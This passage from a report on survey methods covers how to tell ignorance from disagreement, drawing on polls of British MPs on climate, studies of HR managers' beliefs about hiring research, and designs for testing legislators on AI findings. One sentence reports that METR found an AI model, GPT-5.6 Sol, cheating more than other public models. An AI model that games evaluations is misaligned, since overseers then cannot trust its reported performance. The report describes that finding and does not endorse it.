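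For the MPs, this share is (0.149 − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6), or about −0.02, so as a group they did no better than chance. A share can't be negative, but sampling error easily accounts for a figure this close to zero. If 100 MPs had all picked at random, about 17 would have been right, give or take four.

Some MPs may still have known the finding, because the MPs weren't picking at random. Ten times as many chose 2030 as chose 2045, and random picking would produce answers this uneven less than once in a thousand surveys. The larger public samples show that people who didn't know the answer tended to avoid 2025. Kenny and Geese also put the question to the public in Canada, Chile and Germany, and in all four countries fewer than one in six people chose 2025. In Germany, 9.9% of 2,177 people chose it, which is much too far below one in six to be due to chance.

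If people who don't know the answer avoid the right option, the standard correction for guessing lowers the estimate too much. If MPs who didn't know picked 2025 only 5% of the time, the share who knew, *k*, is (0.149 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 10%. If they never picked it, everyone who answered correctly knew the answer, and *k* is 14.9%. The survey is therefore consistent with anywhere from none to about 15% of MPs knowing the answer, before allowing for sampling error. Kenny and Geese call 15% an optimistic estimate, and even that is low for such a widely reported finding.

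Britain's legal target of net zero emissions by 2050 may have led some MPs to choose later dates. More than five times as many chose 2050 as chose 2045, though 2045 is closer to the correct answer, and Kenny and Geese suggest that the MPs who chose 2050 confused the emissions peak with the net-zero target. The popularity of 2030 could have a similar cause, since Britain and many other countries have emissions targets for that year, and MPs who only vaguely remember an important climate date will tend to give one they have heard often.

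The list of options also contributed, because 2025 was the earliest year offered and every wrong answer was therefore too late. Someone guessing at random would have "underestimated the urgency" five times out of six. A deadline so close may also have looked implausible in autumn 2023 to anyone who was guessing. An option such as "emissions should already have peaked" would have allowed people to err in the other direction, and shown how far MPs lean towards late dates when both kinds of error are possible.

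Labour MPs were three times as likely as Conservatives to be right, but the sample had only 32 Labour MPs and 51 Conservatives, of whom about eight and four answered correctly. A rough 95% interval for the 18-point gap runs from 1 to 35 points. Some of the gap may also reflect guessing rather than knowledge. In the public surveys, people in Britain, Canada and Germany who worried more about climate change gave answers closer to 2025, while Kenny and Geese report no significant effect of a university education or of attention to politics. If people had learned the date from the news, those who follow politics should have done better. Worried people may guess earlier dates, and on this question an earlier guess was always closer to the correct answer. The same tendency could have helped Labour MPs.

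Kenny and Geese point out that people may know what the IPCC found without believing it. The question named the IPCC's report, so an MP who thinks the panel is alarmist could still choose 2025. Without a "don't know" option, the survey can't distinguish MPs who wrongly believed the answer was 2050 from those who guessed it. Kenny and Geese say they can't explain why MPs lacked the knowledge, and recommend interviews to find out.

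Even this answer key is slightly imprecise. The survey counted 2025 as correct, but the lead author whom BBC News quoted said that emissions had to peak "before 2025", and a BBC headline that Kenny and Geese cite calls the finding "widely misinterpreted". An MP who remembered "before 2025" would still have chosen 2025 from this list, but might have answered incorrectly if 2024 had also been an option.

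Earlier studies tested politicians on a wider range of climate science. In 2010 researchers tested Peruvian legislators on ten statements from the IPCC's 2007 report, and Kenny and Geese describe the legislators' overall knowledge as poor. A Swedish study that included local politicians suggested that people may know more about the causes of climate change than about its current state and future consequences. One question about a deadline can't show whether British MPs follow the same pattern, and Kenny and Geese warn against generalising from that question to the rest of the IPCC's findings.

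### A poll on whether net zero is essential

In April 2025, YouGov polled 108 MPs for the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British nonprofit, using a question that didn't name a report. Of these MPs, 66% said that reaching net zero is essential to stop climate change, and 10% said the opposite. In *New polling shows confusion among MPs over net zero*, Johnstone compares these answers with the IPCC's statement that limiting warming requires net zero carbon dioxide emissions, and concludes that some MPs are confused.

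Some MPs who did not agree may have been unaware of the IPCC's statement, but an MP who had read it and thought it mistaken would also have failed to agree. Because the question was about what is true, it mixed knowledge of the science with acceptance of it. The answers were also a poor guide to MPs' views on policy. In the same poll, 84% of MPs supported Britain's 2050 target, so at least 18% supported the target without calling net zero essential.

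Another item in the poll did separate having heard a claim from having an opinion on it. It showed Conservative MPs their party leader's statement that "net zero 2050 is impossible". 39% agreed, 29% disagreed, 18% said they had heard it but didn't know what to think, and 14% said they didn't know. The claim is political and has no established correct answer, but a researcher could offer the same replies when asking about a published finding.

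### Personnel managers and the research on hiring

Psychologists have tested human resources (HR) professionals on many more research findings than anyone has tested MPs on. For *HR professionals' beliefs about effective human resource practices*, Rynes, Colbert and Brown (2002) sent a survey to 5,000 American HR professionals and received 959 replies. The survey asked whether they agreed, disagreed or were uncertain about 35 statements on well-established results. *The Research-Practice Gap in Human Resource Management* (Tenhiälä, Giluk and colleagues, 2016) gives the average score as 20 out of 35, or 57%. In later replications, Dutch and Australian HR professionals scored about 60%, and both groups did worst on selection, the choice of whom to hire.

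The correction for guessing would be misleading here because managers who didn't know an answer could say they were uncertain, which gave them no chance of being right by luck. With two options, the correction would reduce 57% to (0.57 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 14%.

The largest gaps were about intelligence and personality tests. Fewer than one manager in five knew that intelligence predicts job performance better than both conscientiousness and values. About half believed that high intelligence is a disadvantage in low-skilled jobs. Rynes's *The Research-Practice Gap in I/O Psychology and Related Fields* cites research against this belief, in which intelligence had a correlation of 0.23 with performance even in completely unskilled jobs, and 0.58 in high-level managerial and professional ones. Most managers also doubted integrity tests, which employers use to identify applicants likely to steal or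 miss work. An analysis that pooled many studies had found a correlation of 0.41 between these tests and supervisors' ratings.

Managers might reasonably miss findings that hardly matter to their jobs, so a test should cover important ones. Rynes, Giluk and Brown (2007), in *The Very Separate Worlds of Academic and Practitioner Periodicals*, asked editorial board members of four journals to name, without a list to choose from, the five most fundamental HR findings that every manager should know. The two most common answers, each given by 22 of the 85 experts with usable replies, were that intelligence is among the strongest predictors of performance and that goals and feedback motivate people. The big gaps in the 2002 survey therefore did concern results that researchers value, but about three-quarters of the experts left each of these two findings off their lists.

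Nearly two decades after the original survey, Fisher, Risavy and colleagues tested 453 practitioners in the United States and Canada for *Selection Myths*. They used ten false statements about selection, eight from the original survey and two new. The practitioners did significantly worse than the managers surveyed in 2002 on four of the eight repeated statements and better on two.

The published table of their results contains a labelling error. For each statement, it gives the percentage of people who answered "false", followed by a bracketed percentage labelled "uncertain". But the average scores in the same table, which count "false" as 0, "uncertain" as 1 and "true" as 3, fit only if the bracketed figures are the people who answered "true". For example, 20.1% of the Americans correctly rejected the statement that conscientiousness beats intelligence, and the bracketed figure is 53.6%.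 If 53.6% answered "true", the remaining 26.3% were uncertain and the average is 3 × 0.536 + 0.263, or 1.87, which matches the table. If 53.6% were uncertain, the average would be 1.33. A reader who trusted the label would think most of these managers were uncertain, when most wrongly answered "true".

With the label corrected, and the two countries combined in proportion to their numbers, the answers look like this:

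| False statement | Said "true" | Uncertain | Said "false" (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for values gives better performance than screening for intelligence | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| The most valid interviews follow each applicant's unique background | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| Conscientiousness predicts performance better than intelligence | 55% | 26% | 20% |
| Emotional intelligence predicts performance better than intelligence | 53% | 20% | 27% |
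| Integrity tests don't work well because so many people lie | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| High intelligence is a disadvantage in a low-skilled job | 31% | 20% | 49% |
| Integrity tests disadvantage racial minorities | 23% | 42% | 35% |

The last of these statements was the only one on which more people said they were uncertain than said "true". Fisher and colleagues didn't ask how sure people were, so some who said "true" may have been guessing. But everyone who said "true" could have said they were uncertain instead, an option the British MPs didn't have.

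The test is weaker because every statement in it was false. Some people tend to agree with questionnaire statements, and someone who agreed with all of them would score zero on this test but would get half the items right if half were true. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have expected some statements to be true. They add that every statement about selection in the 2002 survey was also false, so the same tendency may have enlarged the gap that Rynes, Colbert and Brown found in that area.

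A tendency to agree could also explain a strange result in the replication. Practitioners who said they regularly check whether their hiring methods predict performance did worse on seven of the ten statements than those who said they don't. Those who said they read peer-reviewed research did worse on two and better on none. Reading research seems unlikely to make people more wrong about it. But people who agree with everything will say they read journals and run validity studies, and will also accept every myth. A few dozen of them in an online panel would be enough to produce this pattern. Fisher and colleagues suggest instead that some respondents may have counted popular articles as peer-reviewed and may not have known what a validity study is. In their sample, 57% said they read peer-reviewed research, whereas in 2002 fewer than 1% said they usually read any of three leading journals.

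It is also unclear whether managers' knowledge declined between the two surveys, because they sampled different groups. The original respondents belonged to the Society for Human Resource Management, the main American professional body. The later respondents came from a commercial online panel, and only 65% of them had a traditional HR job, so they may have known less about selection even if knowledge among managers in general had not declined.

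### Whether the managers didn't know or didn't believe

A manager who gave the wrong answer in these surveys may have known the research and rejected it, because the researchers asked whether intelligence predicts performance better than conscientiousness, not whether studies have found that it does. For example, a manager might have read the studies but think that supervisors' ratings, which many of those studies use to measure performance, favor people who resemble their supervisors. The researchers would count her honest answer as a lack of knowledge.

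The researchers sometimes describe managers as unaware of findings and sometimes as disagreeing with them. In a companion article, *Seven common misconceptions about human resource practices*, Rynes, Colbert and Brown (2002) set out to find where practitioners are "most unaware" of research, and picked the seven questions with the greatest "disagreement" between research and belief. Rynes, Giluk and Brown later listed nine findings that more than half the managers either disagreed with or did not know, counting both groups together. Rynes writes that the 2002 survey cannot show whether the managers were unaware of the findings or disbelieved them.

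She and her colleagues thought ignorance more likely because of what managers read. Three-quarters of the managers never opened any of the three leading journals, while 84% usually or always read *HR Magazine*. Rynes, Giluk and Brown searched that magazine's 785 full-length articles from 2000 to 2005 and found none about intelligence and job performance. The *Harvard Business Review* had two such articles among 537. This is good circumstantial evidence of ignorance, but managers may still have heard the result in a lecture or from a consultant and dismissed it.

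Other evidence suggests that employers disbelieve the research. Rynes quotes the psychologist Scott Highhouse, who argues that employers often know about better selection methods but don't think the research applies to them. He attributes this mainly to the beliefs that near-perfect prediction is possible, which makes any real test look weak, and that experience makes people good judges of character.

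Experiments confirm that managers who have been told about research may still not be convinced by it. In one that Rynes describes, Latham and Whyte gave 143 executive MBA students a psychologist's proposal for improving how a company hired clerical staff. Some read only the proposal, and others also read a calculation, made by a standard research method, that it would gain the company $60,208,786. The students who saw the calculation without any further evidence reacted least favourably. Latham and Whyte suggested that such a large sum made the psychologist less credible. In a follow-up with 41 students, an expert on the method appeared on video and then in person to answer questions, and the response was again less favourable than to the proposal alone.

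Rynes also reports an experiment with Caprar and others in which participants read short essays arguing that intelligence, emotional intelligence or fit with the organisation was the best guide to hiring. Participants found the essay on intelligence the least persuasive. Those with higher grades and entrance-exam scores found it more convincing, as one would expect if people resist findings that reflect badly on them. The experiment doesn't show that the managers in the 2002 survey had this motive, but it shows that people can read an accurate summary of research and still give the wrong answer on a factual test.

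*Who Believes Us?* (Colbert, Rynes and Brown, 2005) modelled why some managers agree with HR research more than others. Managers who read academic journals agreed more, which is consistent with the others not knowing the findings. But agreement also depended on managers' job level and on how they saw their company's business strategy. Strategy could easily affect whether a finding seems useful, but it has no obvious bearing on whether a manager remembers it. However, companies with certain strategies may also hire better-read managers, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

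National differences raise the same problem. Tenhiälä and colleagues tested managers in Finland, South Korea and Spain and again found large gaps, particularly on hiring. Beliefs about the interpersonal side of management varied more with national culture than beliefs about its technical side. They also cite a survey of 75 senior European academics, 72% of whom thought some American findings would not transfer to Europe. A Spanish manager who disagrees with an American study may therefore share the view of many professors, so it would be odd to score her as ignorant.

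The Australian replication tested organisational psychologists, who do much of this research, alongside HR practitioners. Fisher and colleagues describe its results as comparable to the American ones but don't give the psychologists' scores separately. In another survey, which Rynes describes, 703 psychologists in the field widely agreed that intelligence tests are valid and fair, but disagreed considerably about whether intelligence is the most important difference between individuals. An examiner could therefore fairly mark managers on whether the tests predict anything, but marking them on whether intelligence matters most would require choosing a side among the specialists.

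The research findings behind the answer key have since changed. Researchers can normally measure job performance only among the people a company hired. If it hired the high scorers, the link between scores and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants, so earlier analysts adjusted their figures upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that these adjustments were systematically too large, and concluded that selection methods predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. On their revised figures, structured interviews may be the strongest predictor instead of intelligence, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance?*, a page from the US Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology.

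Some specialists reject the revision, and it does not necessarily change the correct answer to any particular item from 2002, since intelligence may still predict job performance better than conscientiousness. But a manager who told an examiner in 2002 that psychologists exaggerated the value of intelligence tests would have looked ignorant for holding a view that Sackett's team now partly shares. She may have been right by luck, and the examiner would have had to ask for her reasons to learn whether she had spotted a weakness in the evidence or just disliked the tests.

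### Using these methods for AI findings

Researchers could reuse much of this to test legislators on AI. Savanta's panel shows that it is possible to survey 100 MPs, and the public survey provides a comparison for the MPs' score. The weaknesses are also easy to fix. The right answer should be in the middle of the options, "don't know" should be available, and a set of true-or-false statements should include both kinds. Rynes, Giluk and Brown asked experts to name the findings that practitioners should know. Asking alignment and evaluation researchers to do the same for legislators would guard against a test built around one researcher's favourite papers, and might also show that the experts don't agree on a list.

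At most about 15% of MPs knew a headline climate result, which is a reason to doubt that legislators know an AI result just because the news covered it, but the percentage could be quite different for AI. Personnel managers are a particularly poor model for AI company leaders. A personnel manager can spend a career without meeting anyone who studies employee selection, whereas the head of an AI company employs people who run evaluations and can ask them for the results. Executives of firms that only buy AI systems are much more like personnel managers in this respect.

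An answer key is also much harder to write for AI research. The IPCC's assessment drew on 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and involved 782 authors, and governments approved its summary line by line. The personnel researchers relied on reviews that pooled decades of studies, including one covering 85 years of research on hiring. By contrast, the wet-lab finding rests mainly on Active Site's single trial, and the time-horizon figures come from METR's own tasks and methods, so an examiner has much less basis for asking what "research shows".

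The right answers to questions about AI can also change before a survey is finished. Savanta questioned the MPs about a year and a half after the IPCC published its deadline, and the right answer had not changed. With the same delay, a question about METR's seven-month doubling time would have reached legislators eight months after METR published its faster estimate for recent models. Some legislators would then be marked wrong because they knew the newer estimate. Savanta's fieldwork took about six weeks, and at METR's faster rate, the length of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete would grow by about a quarter in that time.

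## Survey questions that separate ignorance from disagreement

The British MPs and personnel managers who gave wrong answers may have been guessing, misremembering or disagreeing, and the surveys couldn't show which. Other researchers have designed questions that better distinguish these possibilities, but they have mostly tested them on the American public, on subjects such as climate change and health insurance. An invented example is therefore the easiest way to show how such questions would work in a survey about AI.

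Suppose a researcher asks 100 legislators, "Does AI help novices do dangerous laboratory work?" and counts "no" as correct, based on the wet-lab trial's main result. Suppose also that 12 legislators know the result, accept it and answer no. Eight know it but think it irrelevant to newer models, so they answer yes. Thirty are sure that the trial found a large benefit, and they also answer yes. The remaining 50 have no idea but must choose an answer, and they split evenly between yes and no.

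The researcher marks 63 answers wrong: 8 from disagreement, 30 from misbelief and 25 from guessing. But 80 legislators don't know the finding, because 30 misreport it and 50 guessed. If she reports that 63 don't know it, she gets the number wrong and misclassifies many of the people. Eight of those she marked wrong know the finding, and 25 of the 37 she marked right only guessed. The usual correction for guessing doesn't fix this, since it turns 37% correct into −26%. It fails because 30 of these legislators aren't guessing and would pick the wrong answer every time.

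### Asking what a study found and whether it is right

The researcher needs two questions to find the eight legislators who disagree. In the attributed question, she asks whether beginners with language models completed the trial's core tasks significantly more often than beginners without them. In the belief question, she asks whether the legislator thinks today's models would help a beginner do this work. The 12 who accept the result answer no to both, while the eight answer no to the first and yes to the second.

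Kahan's *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* showed how much an attribution can matter. In spring 2014 he surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 Americans and scored their understanding of science with an 18-item test. One true-or-false statement, which he took from the US National Science Foundation, was that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. Among people with average science scores, the relatively non-religious had about an 80% chance of answering "true" and the relatively religious about 30%. Religious respondents with higher scores were no more likely to answer "true", and even at the 99th percentile their chance was only about 23%.

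When the statement began "According to the theory of evolution", the difference between religious and non-religious people disappeared. Religious respondents evidently knew the theory's claim about human origins as well as non-religious respondents with the same science score. Their answers to the original question had reflected their beliefs or, in Kahan's view, their identity.

Kahan found a similar split on climate change. Among people with average science scores, liberal Democrats had close to an 80% chance of saying that the earth is warming mostly because of human activity, while conservative Republicans had less than a 20% chance. He then wrote a climate quiz in which most of the items began "Climate scientists believe that". Scores had no meaningful relationship with political outlook, and people who believed in human-caused warming did no better than people who didn't.

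The evolution result is better evidence for using attributed questions than the climate result, because on evolution Kahan changed only the opening words of the question. The climate items he describes cover different matters from the belief question, such as which gas raises temperatures and whether coasts will flood, and a sceptic might find these easier to answer for reasons unrelated to the wording.

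The main objection to attributed questions is that people can answer them by guessing what scientists would probably think. Most of Kahan's respondents seem to have done this, as they tended to be right only when the correct answer was alarming. At the average quiz score, a conservative Republican had a better than 70% chance of knowing that climate scientists expect coastal flooding. But conservative Republicans also had a 70% chance, and liberal Democrats an 80% chance, of wrongly thinking that climate scientists expect warming to cause more skin cancer. Only about 10% of each group knew that sea levels would not rise if the North Pole's floating ice melted.

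Kahan had expected this and included both alarming truths and alarming falsehoods, so that nobody could score well by always picking the frightening answer. A survey on AI needs the same mixture. A legislator who assumes that safety researchers always report danger would be right that METR found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more than the other public models it had tested, but wrong about the wet-lab trial. One who assumes that they never find anything serious would get only the trial right.

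The question also has to attribute the finding to a specific source. Americans on both sides of the climate dispute tend to think the scientific consensus supports them, and Kahan suspects that many hear a question about "scientific consensus" as a question about whose side they are on. A question about what "AI experts" believe could fail in the same way. Legislators are less able to treat a question as one about sides when it asks for the main result of one named trial.

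### "Don't know" answers and confidence ratings

If the researcher asks only the attributed question and still makes everyone choose an answer, 45 of the 100 legislators will be right, of whom 20 know the result and 25 guessed. To identify the guessers, she can offer "don't know" as an option and ask those who choose an answer how sure they are. If the legislators are candid, 20 will confidently give the right answer, 30 will confidently give the wrong one, and 50 will say they don't know.

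In *Misinformed About the Affordable Care Act?*, Pasek, Sood and Krosnick (2015) used confidence ratings to reassess how misinformed Americans were about the 2010 health-care law. They counted a wrong answer as misinformation only if the respondent was confident in it, whereas some earlier researchers had counted any wrong answer. In two representative surveys of American adults, most people were uncertain about the law's provisions, and confident wrong answers were far less common than wrong answers overall.

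Confident errors were most common on the parts of the law that prominent people had persistently described incorrectly. A survey about AI could usefully look for the same pattern. If legislators were confidently wrong about the wet-lab trial but merely unsure about METR's time horizon, somebody has probably been giving them a false account of the trial. If they were equally unsure about both, they have probably heard little about either.

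The number of people a survey counts as misinformed depends on how confident they must be in a wrong answer. Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, notes that researchers have no standard cutoff. Some count everyone in the top half of the confidence scale and others everyone in the top three-fifths. A researcher surveying legislators should therefore choose the cutoff in advance or publish the whole distribution of confidence.

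Some people are also more willing than others to admit that they don't know. Graham cites research in which women chose "don't know" more often than men and were more aware of their own ignorance. If male legislators guess where female legislators say "don't know", some of those guesses will be right, and a researcher who counts only right answers will think the men know more.

Respondents can also be confident in a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to misinformation. In an earlier study by Graham, about one in ten people were "very" or "absolutely" certain of a wrong answer to questions about officeholders and political rules. He attributes this to the answer options. One option for Senate minority leader was Nancy Pelosi, who served in the House, when Chuck Schumer held the post. People who recognised her name felt sure of the answer. A survey that asked who ran the wet-lab trial, and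 offered METR as an option, could mislead legislators in the same way.

### Asking the same people again

Graham's own objection to confidence ratings is more serious. He doubts that people who say they are certain of something false really are certain. Someone who firmly believes something should give the same answer a few weeks later, so he asked people the same questions twice.

In an August 2018 survey, Americans answered a question about which of four things the federal government spends the least on: foreign aid, Medicare, national defence or Social Security. Only 28.4% correctly chose foreign aid. One to three weeks later, 65.1% of the people who had been right gave the same answer, compared with 48.6% of those who had been wrong. People who had been right were more likely to repeat their answer if they had felt sure of it, but confidence made almost no difference among those who had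 been wrong.

For later surveys Graham wrote questions with two possible answers and asked for certainty as a percentage, from 50% (a coin toss) to 100%. If *c* is a person's certainty in the second survey, then *b*, the belief that remains in her first answer, is

b = c, if she gives the same answer again

b = 1 − c, if she switches to the other answer

Someone who is first 90% sure of "yes" and later 70% sure of "no" has *b* = 0.3. If she still held her first belief firmly, *b* would be about 0.9.

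The table gives averages for people who answered some of these questions wrongly in November 2020 and answered again one or two months later.

| Wrong answer | Certainty in first survey | Belief remaining in second survey |
|---|---|---|
| The Trump administration secured cuts to the budget of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) | 79% | 72% |
| Vaccines cause autism | 76% | 56% |
| Electrons are larger than atoms | 75% | 55% |
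| The world is no warmer than 100 years ago | 81% | 45% |
| The continents do not move | 76% | 43% |

By the second survey, people who had denied that the world is warming thought, on average, that warming was slightly more likely than not. People who had chosen correct answers to the politically controversial questions changed much less, from 84% to 79%.

The pattern also held among people who had claimed to be 100% certain. On the controversial science and COVID-19 questions, their average belief in their answer fell to 77% when it was wrong and 93% when it was right. Graham concludes that most confident wrong answers are "miseducated" guesses, in which people reason from something they know to something they don't.

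One Republican in his sample was 87% sure that President Obama had never released his birth certificate, explaining that if there had been one, the question of where Obama was born would have been settled. A year later the same person was 75% sure that Obama had released it. The first belief was false, but the reasoning behind it was sensible. A legislator who infers the wet-lab trial's result from chatbots' scores on written tests might also form a reasonable but false belief that doesn't last.

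Graham's averages could come from quite different groups of people. An average of 77% could mean that nearly everyone was about 77% sure. It could also mean that 54% were still completely certain and the other 46% had become completely unsure, since 0.54 × 1 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.77. If the 30 misinformed legislators followed the second pattern, about 16 of them would have a firm misbelief and 14 would be guessing. The individual answers are much more useful than the average for deciding what to do about the 30.

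People may also learn the right answer between surveys, perhaps because the first survey made them curious. In the foreign-aid study, the share of right answers rose only from 28.4% to 29.1%, so learning probably explains little of the change there. Graham also checked his later results by measuring people's beliefs twice within one survey. The risk is greater with AI findings because a new study, or a newspaper article about the old one, could appear between surveys.

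Correct answers can also be guesses. Among people who correctly said that the Trump administration had not secured cuts to the CDC's budget, belief in that answer fell from 75% to 54%, close to a coin toss, when they were asked again. The researcher should therefore also ask the question twice of the 20 legislators who correctly state the trial's result. Otherwise, the test for misbelief will be stricter than the test for knowledge.

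A short-lived belief can still affect policy, because a legislator who is sure that AI tripled the beginners' success rate may vote before becoming less sure. But someone who will be less sure in a month anyway probably needs less persuading than someone who has held the belief for years.

Graham also tried to make the confidence ratings more reliable. In two of his surveys, half of the respondents read four short stories about people answering a question on the price of petrol, and judged how certain each person should be. One character knew nothing about the subject and should have said 50%. The exercise took most respondents little more than a minute, and it raised the correlation between the first and second measurements of false beliefs from 0.149 to 0.205. This was a large relative improvement, but the ratings still predicted poorly what a person would say the next time.

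### Paying for accurate answers

All these methods assume that people say what they think, but on political questions they may not. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) describes cheerleading, in which someone believes one answer but gives another to support her party. A legislator whose party opposes AI regulation could know that a study had found a danger and still tell an interviewer that it hadn't.

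Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tested for this by rewarding correct answers. In the first of their two experiments, two groups answered the same factual questions about politics. One group also entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card, and each correct answer improved a person's chances of winning (described in Marginal Revolution, *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay*, 2013).

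Bullock and colleagues also paid people for saying "don't know". According to Graham, they set this payment at 1.2, 1.5 or 2 times what a random guess would earn on average. If a question has *m* options and a right answer earns $1, a random guess earns 1/*m* dollars on average. "Don't know" then earns *a*/*m* dollars, where *a* is the multiplier. A person who wants the most money, and thinks that her best answer has a probability *p* of being right, should give that answer only if

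p > a/m

With four options and a multiplier of 1.5, a respondent should answer only if she thinks she has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. A higher multiplier gives people with a weak hunch a reason to choose "don't know" as well. Graham points out that the method shows little about those who still answer, who may be just above the threshold or completely certain.

Small payments for right answers and for "don't know" sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, found much the same in two nationally representative surveys about the economy. They offered some people money for right answers and asked others to be accurate to help the research, and both approaches significantly reduced party differences. Political Wire's *Paying Survey Respondents Could Mean Better Answers* (2016) quotes a *New York Times*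 report in which paying people a dollar or two made their answers about unemployment and other economic conditions more accurate.

Marginal Revolution cites the raffle experiment as evidence that partisans don't believe what they say. That is probably true of some of them, but the gap between the parties would also shrink if people who had no belief stopped guessing in their party's favour. Bullock and colleagues found that Americans often recognise when they don't know something, which suggests some of the gap came from such guesses. Payment therefore reduces both insincere answers and biased guesses, so a smaller gap doesn't show how common each was.

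Graham used money to measure belief more directly. He offered people a series of choices between winning a prize if their answer was right and winning it with a fixed chance, such as 8 in 10. Someone who prefers betting on her answer to an 8 in 10 chance, but not to a 9 in 10 chance, thinks it is 80% to 90% likely to be right. In one survey, people who had chosen a wrong answer that suited their party gave it an average probability of 65%, compared with 62% among people whose wrong answer didn't suit their party. If party loyalty had been the main reason for the wrong answers that suited people's parties, they should have given those answers a lower probability once money was at stake.

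Paying legislators for answers that match the researcher's key can hide disagreement. The eight who reject the trial's relevance would have a reason to give the answer they think she wants, and she would then count them as accepting the result. Payment is safer with attributed questions, where even a legislator who disagrees can honestly give the answer in the key. Payment also rewards looking up answers. Ethics rules may stop some legislators from accepting the money, and a dollar is unlikely to influence many of the others. An appeal for accuracy, like the one Prior and colleagues used, avoids most of these problems.

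A payment experiment also needs many more people than a survey of legislators can usually provide. Suppose the researcher pays 50 of the 100 legislators, with 25 members of each party in both the paid and unpaid groups. If about half of each set of 25 answer correctly, the 95% margin of error on the change in the party gap is about 39 percentage points. Payment could remove a 30-point gap without the result being statistically significant.

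### Adding a term that doesn't exist

Field's survey of AI professionals did not include an invented term to catch people who overstated their knowledge. A survey of legislators could include one, such as "recursive consent auditing". Some legislators would probably claim to know it, since, as Kahan notes, people will express positions on issues they had never heard of until a pollster asked.

Suppose 40% of a group of legislators say they know scalable oversight, and 15% say they know recursive consent auditing. If people who don't know a term claim to know it at the same rate in both cases, the share who really know scalable oversight is

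k = (R − F) / (1 − F) = (0.40 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.29

where R is the share claiming the real term and F the share claiming the invented one. The formula has the same form as the correction for guessing and a similar weakness, because the two rates may not be the same. Someone who has met the real term in a briefing but can't remember its meaning may be more tempted to claim it than to claim a term she has never seen.

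An invented term may also be too close to a real one. A legislator who claims to know what a "model honesty audit" is may be thinking of a real test with a similar name rather than bluffing. Researchers can reduce this problem by using several invented terms and asking people who claim to know one to explain it briefly.

The same method works for findings. The researcher could list five studies, one of them invented, and ask legislators which ones they have heard of. She should not give the invented study a result, because a legislator might remember it and repeat it in a debate. Afterwards, she should tell everyone which study was invented. Some legislators will still resent the trick and refuse the next survey, which is a serious problem when so few take part.

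### What to do about each group

Three questions are enough to identify the groups in the invented example, provided that people answer candidly and "don't know" is available.

| Group | Number | Answer about the trial's result | Stated confidence | Would today's models help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know and accept the result | 12 | No significant difference | High | No |
| Know it and reject its relevance | 8 | No significant difference | High | Yes |
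| Misreport it | 30 | Large benefit | High | Yes |
| Have no idea | 50 | Don't know | None | Either |

The researcher should look at the answers to the belief question last. Some of the 50 will also say that today's models would help, but they aren't disagreeing with the findings of a trial they have never heard of.

If the researcher asked only the plain question, she might recommend a briefing for the 63 legislators who got it wrong. That would include eight who already know the trial and leave out 25 who have never heard of it but guessed correctly.

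The 50 legislators who have no idea what the trial found need a short, clear account of it, including how few people in either group finished. They have no mistaken belief to correct. The 30 who misreport the result may also need the account to address their mistake. If they think the trial found a large benefit and the account never mentions that claim, they could assume it describes a different study. It also helps to learn where the claim came from, because correcting legislators one at a time will do little good if a witness or lobbyist keeps repeating it.

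The most relevant reply to the eight who disagree would be evidence about newer models, not another summary of the trial. They may also be right, in which case the researcher's answer of "no" to the plain question is wrong. The 12 who accept the result need to hear about newer evidence too, or their knowledge will become outdated.

### Testing legislators instead of the public

Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from ordinary Americans, and officials may answer differently. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Flynn and colleagues, 2021), which Graham cites, compares the factual beliefs of government officials and the public. If the pattern in its title holds for AI findings, officials will score better than voters, but researchers will have just as much reason to separate officials' knowledge from their party loyalty.

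One hundred replies is a realistic number, since the surveys of British MPs and American state legislators had between 100 and 129, but it is small to divide into four groups. If the 100 are a random sample from a large population of legislators, the 95% interval is about 4% to 15% for the 8% who disagree, and about 7% to 20% for the 12% who accept the result. The researcher couldn't tell which of these two groups is larger, but she could say with much more confidence that both are smaller than the group with no idea.

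Surveying people more than once shrinks the sample further. In Graham's foreign-aid study, 2,916 people took the first survey and 1,749 took the second, a loss of 40%. At that rate, about 18 of the 30 misinformed legislators would answer again, and busy legislators may well drop out more often than paid survey respondents.

The survey of state legislators by Jacobson's team let aides answer for the member, and many offices would probably insist on this. An aide can answer the attributed question and may know the trial better than the member does, but can only guess at the member's confidence and beliefs. The researcher therefore loses the information that separates disagreement from misbelief. She should at least record who filled in the form and report members and aides separately. For a technical bill, the aide's knowledge may matter more than the member's.

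Some legislators will refuse any test because a low score would embarrass them if it became public. Those who expect to do badly have the most reason to refuse, so those who take part will probably know more than their colleagues. Others will take part but guess rather than choose "don't know". Prior and colleagues began one survey by telling people that many others don't know the answers, which should make ignorance easier to admit. But they then encouraged everyone to guess on every question. A survey of legislators would do better to use the same reassurance without encouraging guesses.

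A promise of anonymity also helps, though it is harder to keep for small groups. If only two members of a minor party take part and the researcher reports that both described the trial incorrectly, their colleagues can work out who they are.

Legislators can also look up the answers, which is especially easy when a question names the study. Graham asked respondents to promise not to cheat. In some surveys he added an obscure question that few people could answer without searching, and in others he used a technical method to detect cheating. These measures are unlikely to catch a legislator who asks an aide or types the question into a chatbot on her phone. If the chatbot gets the trial wrong, the researcher will record its error as the legislator's false belief. A short interview by telephone or in person makes it harder to look up answers, but it also makes it harder for the legislator to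 admit ignorance.

Looking things up is part of a legislator's job. A legislator who can't recall the wet-lab trial, but can find its main result in two minutes and understand it, is better prepared for a vote than her score from memory suggests. The researcher could have legislators answer some questions from memory and others with whatever help they normally use. If they did badly on the first set and well on the second, they would need someone to tell them that a relevant study exists more than they would need a course on AI research.

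## Calibration and forecasts of AI evaluation results

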